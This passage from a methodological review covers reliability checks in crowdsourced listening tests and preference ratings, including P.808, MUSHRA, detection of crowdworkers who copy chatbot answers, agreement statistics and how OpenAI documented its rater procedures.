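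Something similar happened in the five-day test of noise-removal models described earlier, for which Naderi and Cutler used about 89 new workers each day. The ordinary correlation between runs averaged 0.994, but the ICC was only 0.719. Subtracting the score of the hidden reference (here the untreated noisy speech) raised the ICC to 0.907.

These figures describe averages over many clips, and scores for single clips are less stable. Naderi, Cutler and Ristea (2023), in *Multi-Dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing*, repeated a later test five times. For overall quality, the correlation between runs was roughly 0.97 for models but 0.84 for individual clips.

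### Do the checks improve the data?

Naderi and Cutler also divided the submissions from their five runs into those that passed a check and those that failed it. They then calculated the ICC between runs for each group:

| Check | Raw scores: passed | Raw scores: failed | Differences: passed | Differences: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold item | 0.705 | 0.063 | 0.899 | 0.281 |
| Environment test | 0.685 | 0.451 | 0.901 | 0.455 |
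| Headset detection | 0.588 | 0.605 | 0.825 | 0.818 |
| All checks | 0.719 | 0.286 | 0.907 | 0.556 |

The gold item separated the groups most clearly. Workers who failed it gave scores that hardly agreed from one day to the next.

The true effect is probably smaller than the table suggests. About 89% of submissions passed the screening, so the group that failed was about an eighth as large. Averages of fewer ratings vary more between runs, even if the raters are equally careful. The researchers warn that their figures can't give the exact effect of each check because the groups were unequal. It would have been fairer to compare the failed submissions with equally small random samples of those that passed.

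The headset result is weak evidence about headphones. The software requested a list of connected audio devices from the worker's browser, but browsers leave out many headphones that have no microphone. It found a headset in only 40.1% of sessions, so the "failed" group must have included many people who were wearing headphones. *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026) used a better test, called Huggins pitch, and required workers to pass it again every hour. Each ear gets a slightly different noise, and the listener hears a faint tone only if the two signals stay separate, as they do in headphones.

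Only eight submissions in all five runs failed because of the trapping question, perhaps because the training had included an example of one. Naderi and Cutler did not dismiss the question, since earlier research had found that its presence alone makes workers more careful.

### Comparison ratings online

Naderi, Möller and Cutler (2021), in *Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing*, tried the same approach with CCR, in which the worker rates the second clip against the first. Their gold item was a pair of identical clips, for which the right answer was "about the same". Ratings from three runs with different workers had an ICC of 0.94, but only about 63% of submissions passed the checks. Some of the rejected workers may have been careful, because attentive listeners often report differences between identical sounds.

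The online scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with laboratory scores from the early 1990s. The laboratory listeners had marked down background noise by at most 0.13 points when there was no other damage. Naderi and colleagues suspect that the old test room was noisy, that people listened with one ear, and that they expected telephone calls to sound noisy. They concluded that the laboratory scores were no longer a suitable standard. Their explanation for the mismatch came after the disappointing result, but it is plausible, and the online scores did fall as the researchers added noise.

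In an earlier version of the test, workers could play the two clips in any order. Some then compared the clip they had heard last with the other one, which reversed their answer. Gold items made of two identical clips could not reveal this error, because "about the same" is correct in both directions. The researchers replaced the two players with one that always played the clips in order. The same problem could arise when developers ask people how much better answer B is than answer A, and some people read B first.

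### Newer tests and generative speech

In 2025, Lechler and colleagues checked an online version of MUSHRA against expert listeners at their company, Cisco, using four speech codecs and 40 recordings. Workers on both Prolific and MTurk ranked the codecs in the same order as the experts. The correlation with the experts' scores was 0.95 for Prolific and about 0.90 for MTurk. Repeating the tests months later gave nearly the same results (0.98 and 0.99), so MTurk's scores were consistent even though they were further from the experts'. MTurk also needed about 25 responses per item for stable results, compared with 15 on Prolific.

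In *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*, Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025) translated the P.808 listening test for a competition between systems that clean up damaged speech. In the first round, 82.3% of crowdworkers' submissions passed the reliability checks in English, but only 62.8% passed in German, 41.1% in Chinese and 28.9% in Japanese.

They also found a more worrying failure, in which one generative system often replaced the speaker's sounds with different ones, producing fluent speech with the wrong words. It scored lowest of all the entries for preserving speech sounds, yet its MOS of 3.34 was the second highest, and it came first in English. The workers had passed the checks, but in an ACR test they never hear the original, so they may not realise that the words have changed. Sach and colleagues recommend using native listeners and measuring separately whether the speech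 sounds are preserved. Raters of chatbot answers face the same difficulty when a fluent answer contains a false statement that they cannot detect just by paying attention.

### Which checks work for written answers?

Some of P.808's checks need little change for text, while others have no real equivalent:

| P.808 check | Use with written answers |
|---|---|
| Hearing test | Replace it with a reading test in the language of the answers |
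| Headphone check | No equivalent, although phones may be unsuitable for comparing long answers |
| Environment test | Use a pair with a subtle error to check whether the worker is alert |
| Playing every clip in full | Record scrolling and time, though neither proves that the worker read the answer |
| Training and gold items | Keep them for faults that informed people agree on |
| Trapping question | Hide an instruction in the text to catch people who skim |
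| Varied scores | Look for people who always choose the same side |

The last check should flag identical scores only when the batch contains answers of clearly different quality, because a person who rates 12 good answers "good" may be right.

*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) shows how P.808's controls can be applied to preference tests. Listeners on Prolific heard two versions of a customer-service agent's reply. One group chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and the other chose the one they would prefer to talk to. Each session had up to 30 comparisons and four attention checks, and different listeners heard each pair in opposite orders. After exclusions, the first of two studies had 13,649 judgements from 455 people. The two questions produced different results, so even with these controls,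 a developer who asked only about human-likeness could have misjudged which agent listeners would prefer to talk to.

### Workers who use AI

P.808's checks were designed to catch workers who are careless, badly equipped or trying to get paid without listening. They were not designed to catch workers who hand the task to a chatbot. An AI model can follow a trapping question's instructions and may do better than a tired person on a gold item. Listening tests are somewhat protected because giving a chatbot a sound clip is harder than pasting in text, but text comparisons lack this protection.

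Estimates of how often crowdworkers use AI to answer vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk, even though both groups had approval rates above 98%. The strongest signs were copying and pasting. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm who had used AI.

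*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports clear signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to some studies run by the laboratory that produced the paper. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had experience collecting free text from crowdworkers, 44 said they had seen AI use in their data. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

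Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a larger study that found a much lower rate. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that was probably not written by a person, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, so it had an interest in the result. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, writes that the rate of AI agents exceeded 1% only on MTurk.

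These studies do not all measure the same kind of AI use, and a tool that catches a fully automated agent completing a survey may miss a person who pastes one question into a chatbot. They agree that MTurk is the riskier platform, which is a concern for P.808 because its toolkit runs there and most of its validation took place there. However, odd responses can also come from people who are not using AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* criticises researchers who assumed that anyone who failed an attention check was a bot.

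Simple countermeasures have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, but in groups of 50 this was a drop of at most four people, which could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk made the data worse. In separate trials, AI agents that could operate a browser often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. Asking "Are you an AI?" may catch some agents, but not a person copying answers by hand. In *Authenticity checks*, Gordon (2026) reports Prolific's claim that its own check identified AI agents with 100% accuracy, but this was an internal test of a product the company sells.

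### Detecting copied choices

Most of these methods look for signs in written text or typing. A preference task may produce only a click, so the developer has to look for patterns across many choices. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a method that needs no correct answers:

1. The developer asks an AI model to judge the same pairs as the workers.
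2. The developer groups together all the pairs on which the model gave the same answer.
3. Within each group, the developer calculates how often a worker agrees with another worker about the same pair.
4. The developer subtracts how often the two would agree if their answers came from different pairs.

Suppose the model chose A in 100 pairs, and other workers chose A in 70 of them. A worker who copied the model would choose A every time and agree with the others 70% of the time, both on the same pair and on different pairs. Their score is the difference between these two rates, so it would be zero. A careful worker who also chose A in 70 pairs would match the others' answers on different pairs 58% of the time by chance. If they agreed on 75% of the same pairs, their score would be 17 percentage points. That extra agreement shows that the worker noticed something in the answers that the model's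 choices did not capture.

The researchers tested this on a preference dataset of 10,461 comparisons by replacing some workers with simulated cheats. Given one real worker and one cheat, the method scored the real worker higher about 85% of the time. Older methods did so 65–70% of the time.

This method is useful for estimating how much of a dataset is suspect, but less useful for deciding whom to reject, because some real workers scored below the average cheat. It works best when the developer's model resembles the one that workers are copying. The cheats in the test copied every answer, whereas a real worker might ask a chatbot only about the difficult pairs. Like other screening by agreement, the method would also give low scores to sincere people with unusual tastes.

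Undetected copying can make an AI model look better than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) openly gave annotators AI suggestions for a subjective labelling task. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1 when graded against labels that people had produced alone. It scored 0.79 against labels that people had produced with its suggestions, even though several people had reviewed each label.

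## Measuring consistency, disagreement and precision

Raters who all copy their ratings from the same chatbot will agree with one another, so high agreement does not prove that the ratings are good. Developers need to check three things separately. Test-retest consistency is how closely one rater's repeated judgements of the same item agree. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different raters agree on the same item. Validity is whether the ratings measure what the developer wants to know, such as how helpful an answer is.

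### How the three come apart

| High | Low | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Agreement | One rater calls a remark offensive both times, and another calls it harmless both times |
| Agreement | Validity | Listeners all praise fluent speech whose words are wrong |
| Agreement | Consistency | Everyone marks a clip down beside better clips and up beside worse ones |
| Validity | Consistency | Each rater's scores wander, but the errors cancel and the average is right |

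*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses the offensive remark "You're being ridiculous" as an example. Both raters are reliable, but they have different thresholds for what counts as offensive.

Average ratings can also be much more consistent than the individual people who give them. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new people re-rated 30 items, and their average scores correlated at 0.98 with the original averages. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its votes into random halves and found reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975, where 1 is perfect. Neither result shows whether the same person would give the same answer twice.

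### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who choose between A and B by tossing a coin will agree half the time. A standard correction for such luck is

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. If two raters each choose A half the time and agree on 75% of pairs, their corrected agreement is 0.5.

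The correction matters most when one answer is very common. Two raters who each call 90% of answers safe would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 90%, their corrected agreement is 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha, a widely used measure, applies the same correction to disagreements. It can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5, and it works even if raters judged different sets of items.

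### How many repeats are enough?

To measure consistency, the developer has to show people some items twice. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of repeats that match and n is the number of repeats. If raters give the same answer on 80% of 500 repeats, the margin is 3.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 76.5% and 83.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many repeats.

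The formula assumes the repeats are independent, but some people are more consistent than others. If 50 raters each do ten repeats and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the margin grows to about 4.8 points.

Repeats are fairly cheap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a project buys 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, and repeating 5% of them adds 500 ratings and $250. They advise leaving at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and giving each rater at least 15–20 repeats. For a rater who is 80% consistent, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 17.5 percentage points. That is usually precise enough to spot someone who guesses, but not to rank careful raters.

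Few preference studies test whether participants make the same choices when they judge the same pairs again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on personal information from earlier conversations. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated their comparisons. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

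With 75 repeats, the margin of error on the overall rate is 10.6 percentage points, and probably larger because only ten people took part. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless trained their reward model only on the 291 pairs with strong preferences.

A rate of 68% is compatible with a fairly firm preference. Someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time will match their own earlier choice in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of repeats. A person answering at random would match less than half the time, because participants could also call the two answers "about the same" on the second occasion.

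### How many raters are enough?

According to the ITU, 20 raters are often enough for a MUSHRA test if the laboratory tightly controls the equipment and the raters' behaviour. The right number depends on how much raters vary and how small a difference the laboratory wants to detect.

Suppose 20 raters score two codecs, and the difference between each rater's two scores has a standard deviation of 15 points across the panel. The margin of error for the average difference is then about 7 points, and halving it would take about 80 raters. If the true difference is 10 points, a panel of 20 has roughly an 80% chance of detecting it. The same panel would usually miss a difference of 3 or 4 points, so failing to detect a difference does not rule out one of that size.

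The ITU also lets a laboratory analyse results as they arrive and stop recruiting raters once the results are statistically significant. This saves time but makes false positives more likely. A laboratory that compares two equally good codecs and checks after 5, 10, 15 and 20 raters, with the usual 5% cut-off each time, will get a false positive about 13% of the time. Laboratories should fix the number of raters in advance or use a stricter cut-off for each check.

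MUSHRA reports must give the median score and the interquartile range. The interquartile range shows how much raters differ and does not shrink as the panel grows, so it does not measure confidence about the median, although the ITU describes it that way. Readers also need the confidence interval, which the ITU asks for. Even a narrow interval strictly applies only to listeners like those in the test.

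### What a majority vote adds

Developers often collect several votes on an item and keep the majority answer. If each vote is right 73% of the time, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.73³ + 3 × 0.73² × 0.27 = 0.82

If each rater is right 73% of the time and raters' errors are independent, a majority of five is right 87% of the time. According to *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021), the assumption of independence often fails in practice. Suppose that every rater gets the same 20% of items wrong, but that raters do well enough on the rest to be right 73% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right 78% of the time and a majority of five 80%. Adding more raters cannot raise accuracy above 80%, because they would all get the same 20% of items wrong.

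On matters of taste, no vote is right or wrong, and majority voting exaggerates the popular view. Keeping every vote avoids this. If 73% of people prefer short answers, the majority of five raters will favour the short answer 87% of the time. A reward model would learn a reward gap of about 1.0 from the individual votes, but about 1.9 from the majority labels.

### When raters form two camps

An average score can represent an opinion that no listener holds. Suppose codec A sounds muffled and codec B sounds metallic. Half the listeners mind the metallic sound more and give A 80 and B 40, and the other half do the reverse. Both codecs average 60, even though every listener strongly prefers one to the other.

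The ITU has seen this in real tests, where groups of listeners held different opinions about particular faults. It tells analysts to start with a histogram, and if this clearly shows more than one peak, to "analyse the distribution separately". In the example, that means reporting the two groups of listeners on their own. MUSHRA also has a coefficient for detecting several peaks:

b = (g² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

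Here n is the number of scores and g is their skewness, which is zero when the distribution is symmetrical. The excess kurtosis, k, is zero for a bell curve and negative when the scores have thin tails or form two clusters. The coefficient lies between 0 and 1, and the ITU treats a value above 5/9 (about 0.56) as a sign of more than one peak. In a large panel, the fraction after k is close to 3, which gives these values:

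| Distribution of scores | b |
|---|---|
| One bell curve | 0.33 |
| Scores spread evenly over a range | 0.56 |
| Two equal groups averaging 20 and 80 | 0.72 |
| Two equal groups averaging 35 and 65 | 0.49 |

Both examples with two groups assume a standard deviation of 10 within each group. The groups at 35 and 65 would form two clear peaks on a histogram, but the coefficient does not detect them. It can also wrongly indicate two groups when most scores are near 100 and a few are spread out below. The histogram is therefore the better guide, provided there are enough raters to show the shape of the distribution. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 chatbot answers so that researchers could study the spread of opinion. Many preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so they cannot show whether raters split into two groups.

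### Comparing laboratories

Groups can also differ between laboratories. For the audio dataset *ODAQ*, 14 expert listeners in Germany and 12 in the United States took the same MUSHRA test with the same headphones and software. The American scores were generally higher, by about 6 to 12 points for the low-pass anchors, but the gap shrank as quality improved. For one type of damage, gaps left by the codec in the sound's spectrum, the two laboratories' averages were almost identical at every quality level.

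The researchers suggest that German and English speakers may interpret the scale's labels differently, but that alone would not explain why the scores for spectral gaps matched. The panels were also small. If listeners' personal averages have a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between groups of 14 and 12 people has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a few generous listeners could account for much of the difference in scores.

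A third laboratory later showed that training can shift scores too. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ*, 16 American students trained for the test in two groups of eight. The instructor told one group which recordings were the anchors and never mentioned anchors to the other. The group that knew about the anchors scored them more than 10 points lower among recordings with other kinds of damage than among other low-pass recordings. The other students and the original experts scored them about the same in both settings. Both student groups could still distinguish the quality levels, and their results were consistent with the experts' except that their scores were slightly higher.

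The dataset has kept growing, and *ODAQ-Collection* (2026) contains 18,984 individual ratings. Publishing each listener's scores lets other researchers check for differences between groups of listeners and between laboratories that the averages would hide.

### When one person gives different answers

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two public datasets to test their concern that many ratings do not reflect real preferences. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants rated chatbot answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the number the software recorded. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

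Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated identical or very similar material more than once. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points, because that was about one standard deviation of the differences. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Some participants gave very different ratings to identical or similar items. One PRISM participant saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated the answer 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms participant gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that the researchers considered equivalent.

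The researchers then classified 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had made one up on the spot in 14. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

These 44 cases cannot show how common such ratings are, because the researchers included only pairs that differed by at least 15 points. The classification also depends on their judgement. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, so they put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the "no preference" group.

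The "Hello" ratings could also reflect a context effect. PRISM participants saw up to four answers to their opening message, and they may have rated a plain greeting lower beside a charming one than beside a broken one. The score would then be a poor measure of the greeting by itself, but the person could still have had a preference.

The headline rates also need careful interpretation. Only 65 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. The answers in the other 71 differed, so different scores may have been correct.

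The 673 PluriHarms comparisons involved only seven pairs of prompts. For four of these pairs, the researchers expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful. The 240 comparisons counted as inconsistent include about 106 in which people sensibly rated that prompt more than 15 points higher.

For the three pairs of prompts that should have scored the same, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. This is stronger evidence, but it depends on one researcher's judgment of which prompts were equivalent. On average, participants scored one of the reactor prompts 15 points above the other, so many may have seen a real difference.

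### Does filtering change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect judgements of harm. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within a theme / variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The paper's abstract gives the gap between the halves, more than 13 points, as the shift in average ratings from filtering out inconsistent raters.

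The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency because it is not based on repeated items. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to run from benign to harmful, so scores within a theme should vary. A rater who gives every privacy prompt 70 and every finance prompt 30 has a ratio of zero, while one who gives a harmless privacy question 5 and a request for stolen records 95 has a much higher ratio but may be more careful.

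According to the abstract, filtering also reverses the majority's harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts. To calculate this, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most of them scored a prompt above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the low-ratio half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the high-ratio half changed it on 11. The published figure seems to add the two results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

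Some reversals would probably occur whichever raters were removed. Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of their prompts to be near the middle of the harm scale, where a small change in the average can reverse a verdict. A fairer test would also remove a random half of the raters and count the reversals.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting raters in this way improves a reward model. Their examples are a good reason to include repeated items in new datasets, but not to discard half the raters in old ones.

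### Noise or a difference in values?

Other researchers treat disagreement as information. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, and signal when it comes from people's own beliefs and experiences. Li and colleagues take this view of the same PluriHarms ratings. They found that people with more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, while more educated people rated them as less harmful.

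Personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues note that this share could not be large, because most of the variation was between prompts. Noise could still account for much of the rest. Kirk and colleagues found that people disagreed even when they discussed the same question, such as whether God exists, but acknowledge that their slider added some noise to each person's scores.

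Repeated items can help to separate the two explanations. Suppose that 100 people compare two answers, and 60 choose A. They may all have the same weak preference, or they may belong to two firm camps:

| | Votes for A | Same person agrees with own earlier choice | Two different people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| 60 people always pick A, 40 always pick B | 60% | 100% | 52% |

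A 60–40 vote can arise because people have different lasting preferences or because each person's choice varies from one vote to the next. One round of voting can't distinguish these cases, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of about 0.41 in both. Having the same people vote again on the same comparison helps distinguish them. If people agree with their own earlier votes no more often than they agree with one another, there is no sign of lasting differences between them. The more their self-agreement exceeds their agreement with others, the more their preferences differ.

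*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) provides data for such a comparison. Annotators rated the similarity of two chatbot answers on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Two annotators' ratings of overall similarity were within one point of each other in only 78.1% of comparisons, which suggests that part of their disagreement was stable. Agreement within one point is a lenient test, however, since two people picking numbers at random would reach it 52% of the time.

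Annotators can also review their own decisions. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. Two months later, they checked all the answers and explanations without knowing who had written them. An answer that its author later rejects is probably a mistake, but if the author still accepts it when the others don't, it may be a reasonable alternative reading.

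Chew and colleagues used these data to see whether errors came mainly from difficult items or from particular annotators. The item mattered more than the annotator when they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, but the annotator mattered far more when they counted only answers that the author later rejected. The size of the annotator effect is uncertain because there were only four annotators, but the reversal shows how much the result depends on whose view counts as correct.

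Consistent ratings are not necessarily valid. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can choose the same response every time, even when comparisons are repeated after a delay with the positions swapped. To detect this misreading, the developer has to ask raters how they understood the question.

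## Which controls published preference datasets report

Outsiders can run few of these checks on a dataset they download. If the files do not identify the raters, nobody can tell whether one person answered consistently. If the developer did not keep the positions of the two answers, nobody can test whether raters favoured the one on the left. Readers then have to rely on the developer's description of how the data were collected.

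A dataset's published description may omit a control that was used. For example, a developer may have shuffled every pair and thought it too obvious to mention. But readers cannot judge or repeat a control without a description of it.

### What a listening-test report should contain

The ITU's separate standard for reporting MOS, P.800.2, *Mean opinion score interpretation and reporting* (2016), sets out the minimum information that should accompany a score. Fora Soft, a software company, summarises this as the method, the scale, the panel and the test conditions.

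The reporting requirements for a MUSHRA test are much more extensive. The ITU asks for enough detail for a knowledgeable person to repeat the study. The laboratory must describe how it selected, trained and screened the raters, what instructions it gave them, how it chose the excerpts, and how it processed the scores. If it used a non-standard anchor, it must supply the definition and code needed to recreate it. It must also report the dimensions of the room and each loudspeaker's response at the listener's seat, measured with the furniture in place.

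A dataset card, the web page that describes a downloadable dataset, usually gives the number of examples, the meaning of each field, the licence and the intended use. It may name the company that supplied the raters, but it seldom reports how many people that company rejected or how long the others worked each day. Someone could train a model using the information on the card but would need more detail to repeat the collection.

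The comparison is a little unfair because it measures dataset developers' practice against the ITU's recommendations, which audio researchers do not always follow either. The ITU complains that people often use the name MUSHRA for tests with no reference or anchors.

### Surveys of annotation reporting

Two surveys show how often researchers in natural language processing (NLP) describe their raters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 conference papers published between 2018 and 2025. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covered 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long pieces of generated text.

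| Detail | Tasks reporting it (Kunilovskaya and colleagues) | Papers reporting it (Mei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 90.4% | 35% |
| Number of items rated | 86.0% | 85% |
| Number of raters | – | 77% |
| Guidelines for raters | 34.1% | About 50% |
| Payment | – | 29% |
| Rater training | 18.7% | – |
| Filtering of poor data | – | 6% |

The gap in the first row is probably mostly due to different definitions. Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked for a recruitment strategy, such as using students or crowdworkers, while Mei and colleagues looked for the platform where researchers found participants. A paper that mentions "three graduate students" could meet the first definition but not the second.

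Mei and colleagues checked each paper for 20 details and expected most studies to give 15 or 16 of them. The median was seven, even though they gave credit for any information at all. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, which calculates how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The ITU suggests this calculation for MUSHRA tests.

Even an audit of reporting can contain reporting errors. In their methods section, Mei and colleagues give 81% agreement between their own annotators on yes-or-no questions, but they give 73% in a sample paragraph they offer other researchers as a template.

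Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details. On a hand-checked sample, it matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. They found that reporting improved between 2018 and 2021 but more slowly after 2022, when the field's main conferences introduced a checklist for authors. Researchers also described their raters in less detail when evaluating a model than when building a dataset.

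Both surveys cover many kinds of conference papers, not just those on preference datasets, and neither treats a missing detail as proof that researchers skipped a step. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) looked more directly at the companies that train on preferences by examining public documents for six families of language models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The companies mostly explained what their raters had to do, but gave few details of how they selected and trained raters, chose prompts or filtered the data. In recent documents, companies disclosed less about how they collected human feedback.

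### OpenAI's early collections

Some of the fullest descriptions are among the oldest. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers described a system similar to the gold items in P.808. They first taught the task to a few trusted workers from Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. Scale then mixed benchmark items with known answers into its freelancers' work to estimate each person's reliability.

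The benchmark items came from the original language model. At first they looked like the rest of the work, but the model's writing changed during training, and an observant worker could then have told the benchmark items from the new outputs. A developer who uses gold items over several rounds therefore has to update them along with the model.

The researchers also gave 5% of questions to five different people. An author and a worker chose the same answer 44% of the time on the sentiment task and 38% on the summary task. Both rates are above the 25% that guessing among four options would produce, but after the usual correction for chance they are about 0.25 and 0.17, which is still low.

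OpenAI later admitted in *Learning to summarize with human feedback* that these workers had often given high ratings to summaries its researchers considered average. Unmarked checks had not prevented this. Gold items can only enforce the standard of whoever chose the right answers, and here that standard apparently differed from the researchers'.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that preference tasks often have no agreed answer to check against. It also reports that noise in real preference datasets often exceeds 20%. Some of that noise may be sincere disagreement.

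For its next project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and worked with them directly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the procedure:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a small group of raters, and wrote instructions.
2. New raters took paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they saw at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why.
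3. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.
4. Before each comparison, raters wrote down what they understood from the summaries alone. They then gave their preference on a nine-point scale of confidence.
5. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could measure agreement and discuss disputed cases.

The fourth step has no close parallel in the audio standards. Someone who reads the original post first may unconsciously fill in what a vague summary leaves out. Writing down an interpretation of the summary before reading the post makes those gaps easier to notice.

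OpenAI's raters could discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. The ITU lets trainees in a MUSHRA test point out faults to one another, but tells them not to discuss how they interpret the scale. Whether raters discussed their answers matters when reading agreement figures. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may correct mistakes, but it also makes the answers less independent.

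For summaries from one early model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). The raters therefore did about as well as could be expected, given how often the researchers disagreed among themselves. Across the training data, two raters agreed 72% of the time, or about 0.44 after correcting for chance, with two options and ties excluded. The researchers knew that the majority vote of three raters would match their own judgments more often, but they usually collected one label per comparison to cover more material.

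To check for drift in the raters' judgments, they also included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same baseline model in most batches, and tracked how often raters preferred each kind. The share stayed roughly constant, within the noise. This check can miss small changes when there are few comparisons. With 400 in each of two batches, for example, a change of less than about 7 percentage points could easily be chance. The pairs also need not be the same in each batch, so a change in their difficulty could hide a change in the raters or be mistaken for one.

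The drift check mattered because OpenAI retrained its reward model on all the labels collected so far, while the models supplying the summaries kept changing. The researchers acknowledged that they had no systematic plan for choosing those models.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives unusually specific criteria for selecting raters. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and named the subjects and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers on the first two tasks and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies. It treated these thresholds as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively.

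OpenAI's raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Nine answers form 36 pairs, so one ranking could supply up to 36 training comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because a rater's misreading of the prompt could affect all of them. OpenAI encouraged raters to use ties but dropped the ties before training the reward model.

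Raters who produced training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. These rates are close to those for summaries, even though the prompts were far more varied.

OpenAI also disclosed that it told raters to put helpfulness first when it collected training data, but told them in the final evaluation that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more. An audio laboratory would have a similar mismatch if it selected a codec for pleasant sound and then tested it for fidelity. Readers can account for the change only because the researchers reported it, along with long extracts from the final instructions.

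The labelling appendix has little on fatigue. In a satisfaction survey, six of 19 raters agreed that the task was repetitive and seven disagreed, but their answers don't show how long they worked without a break.

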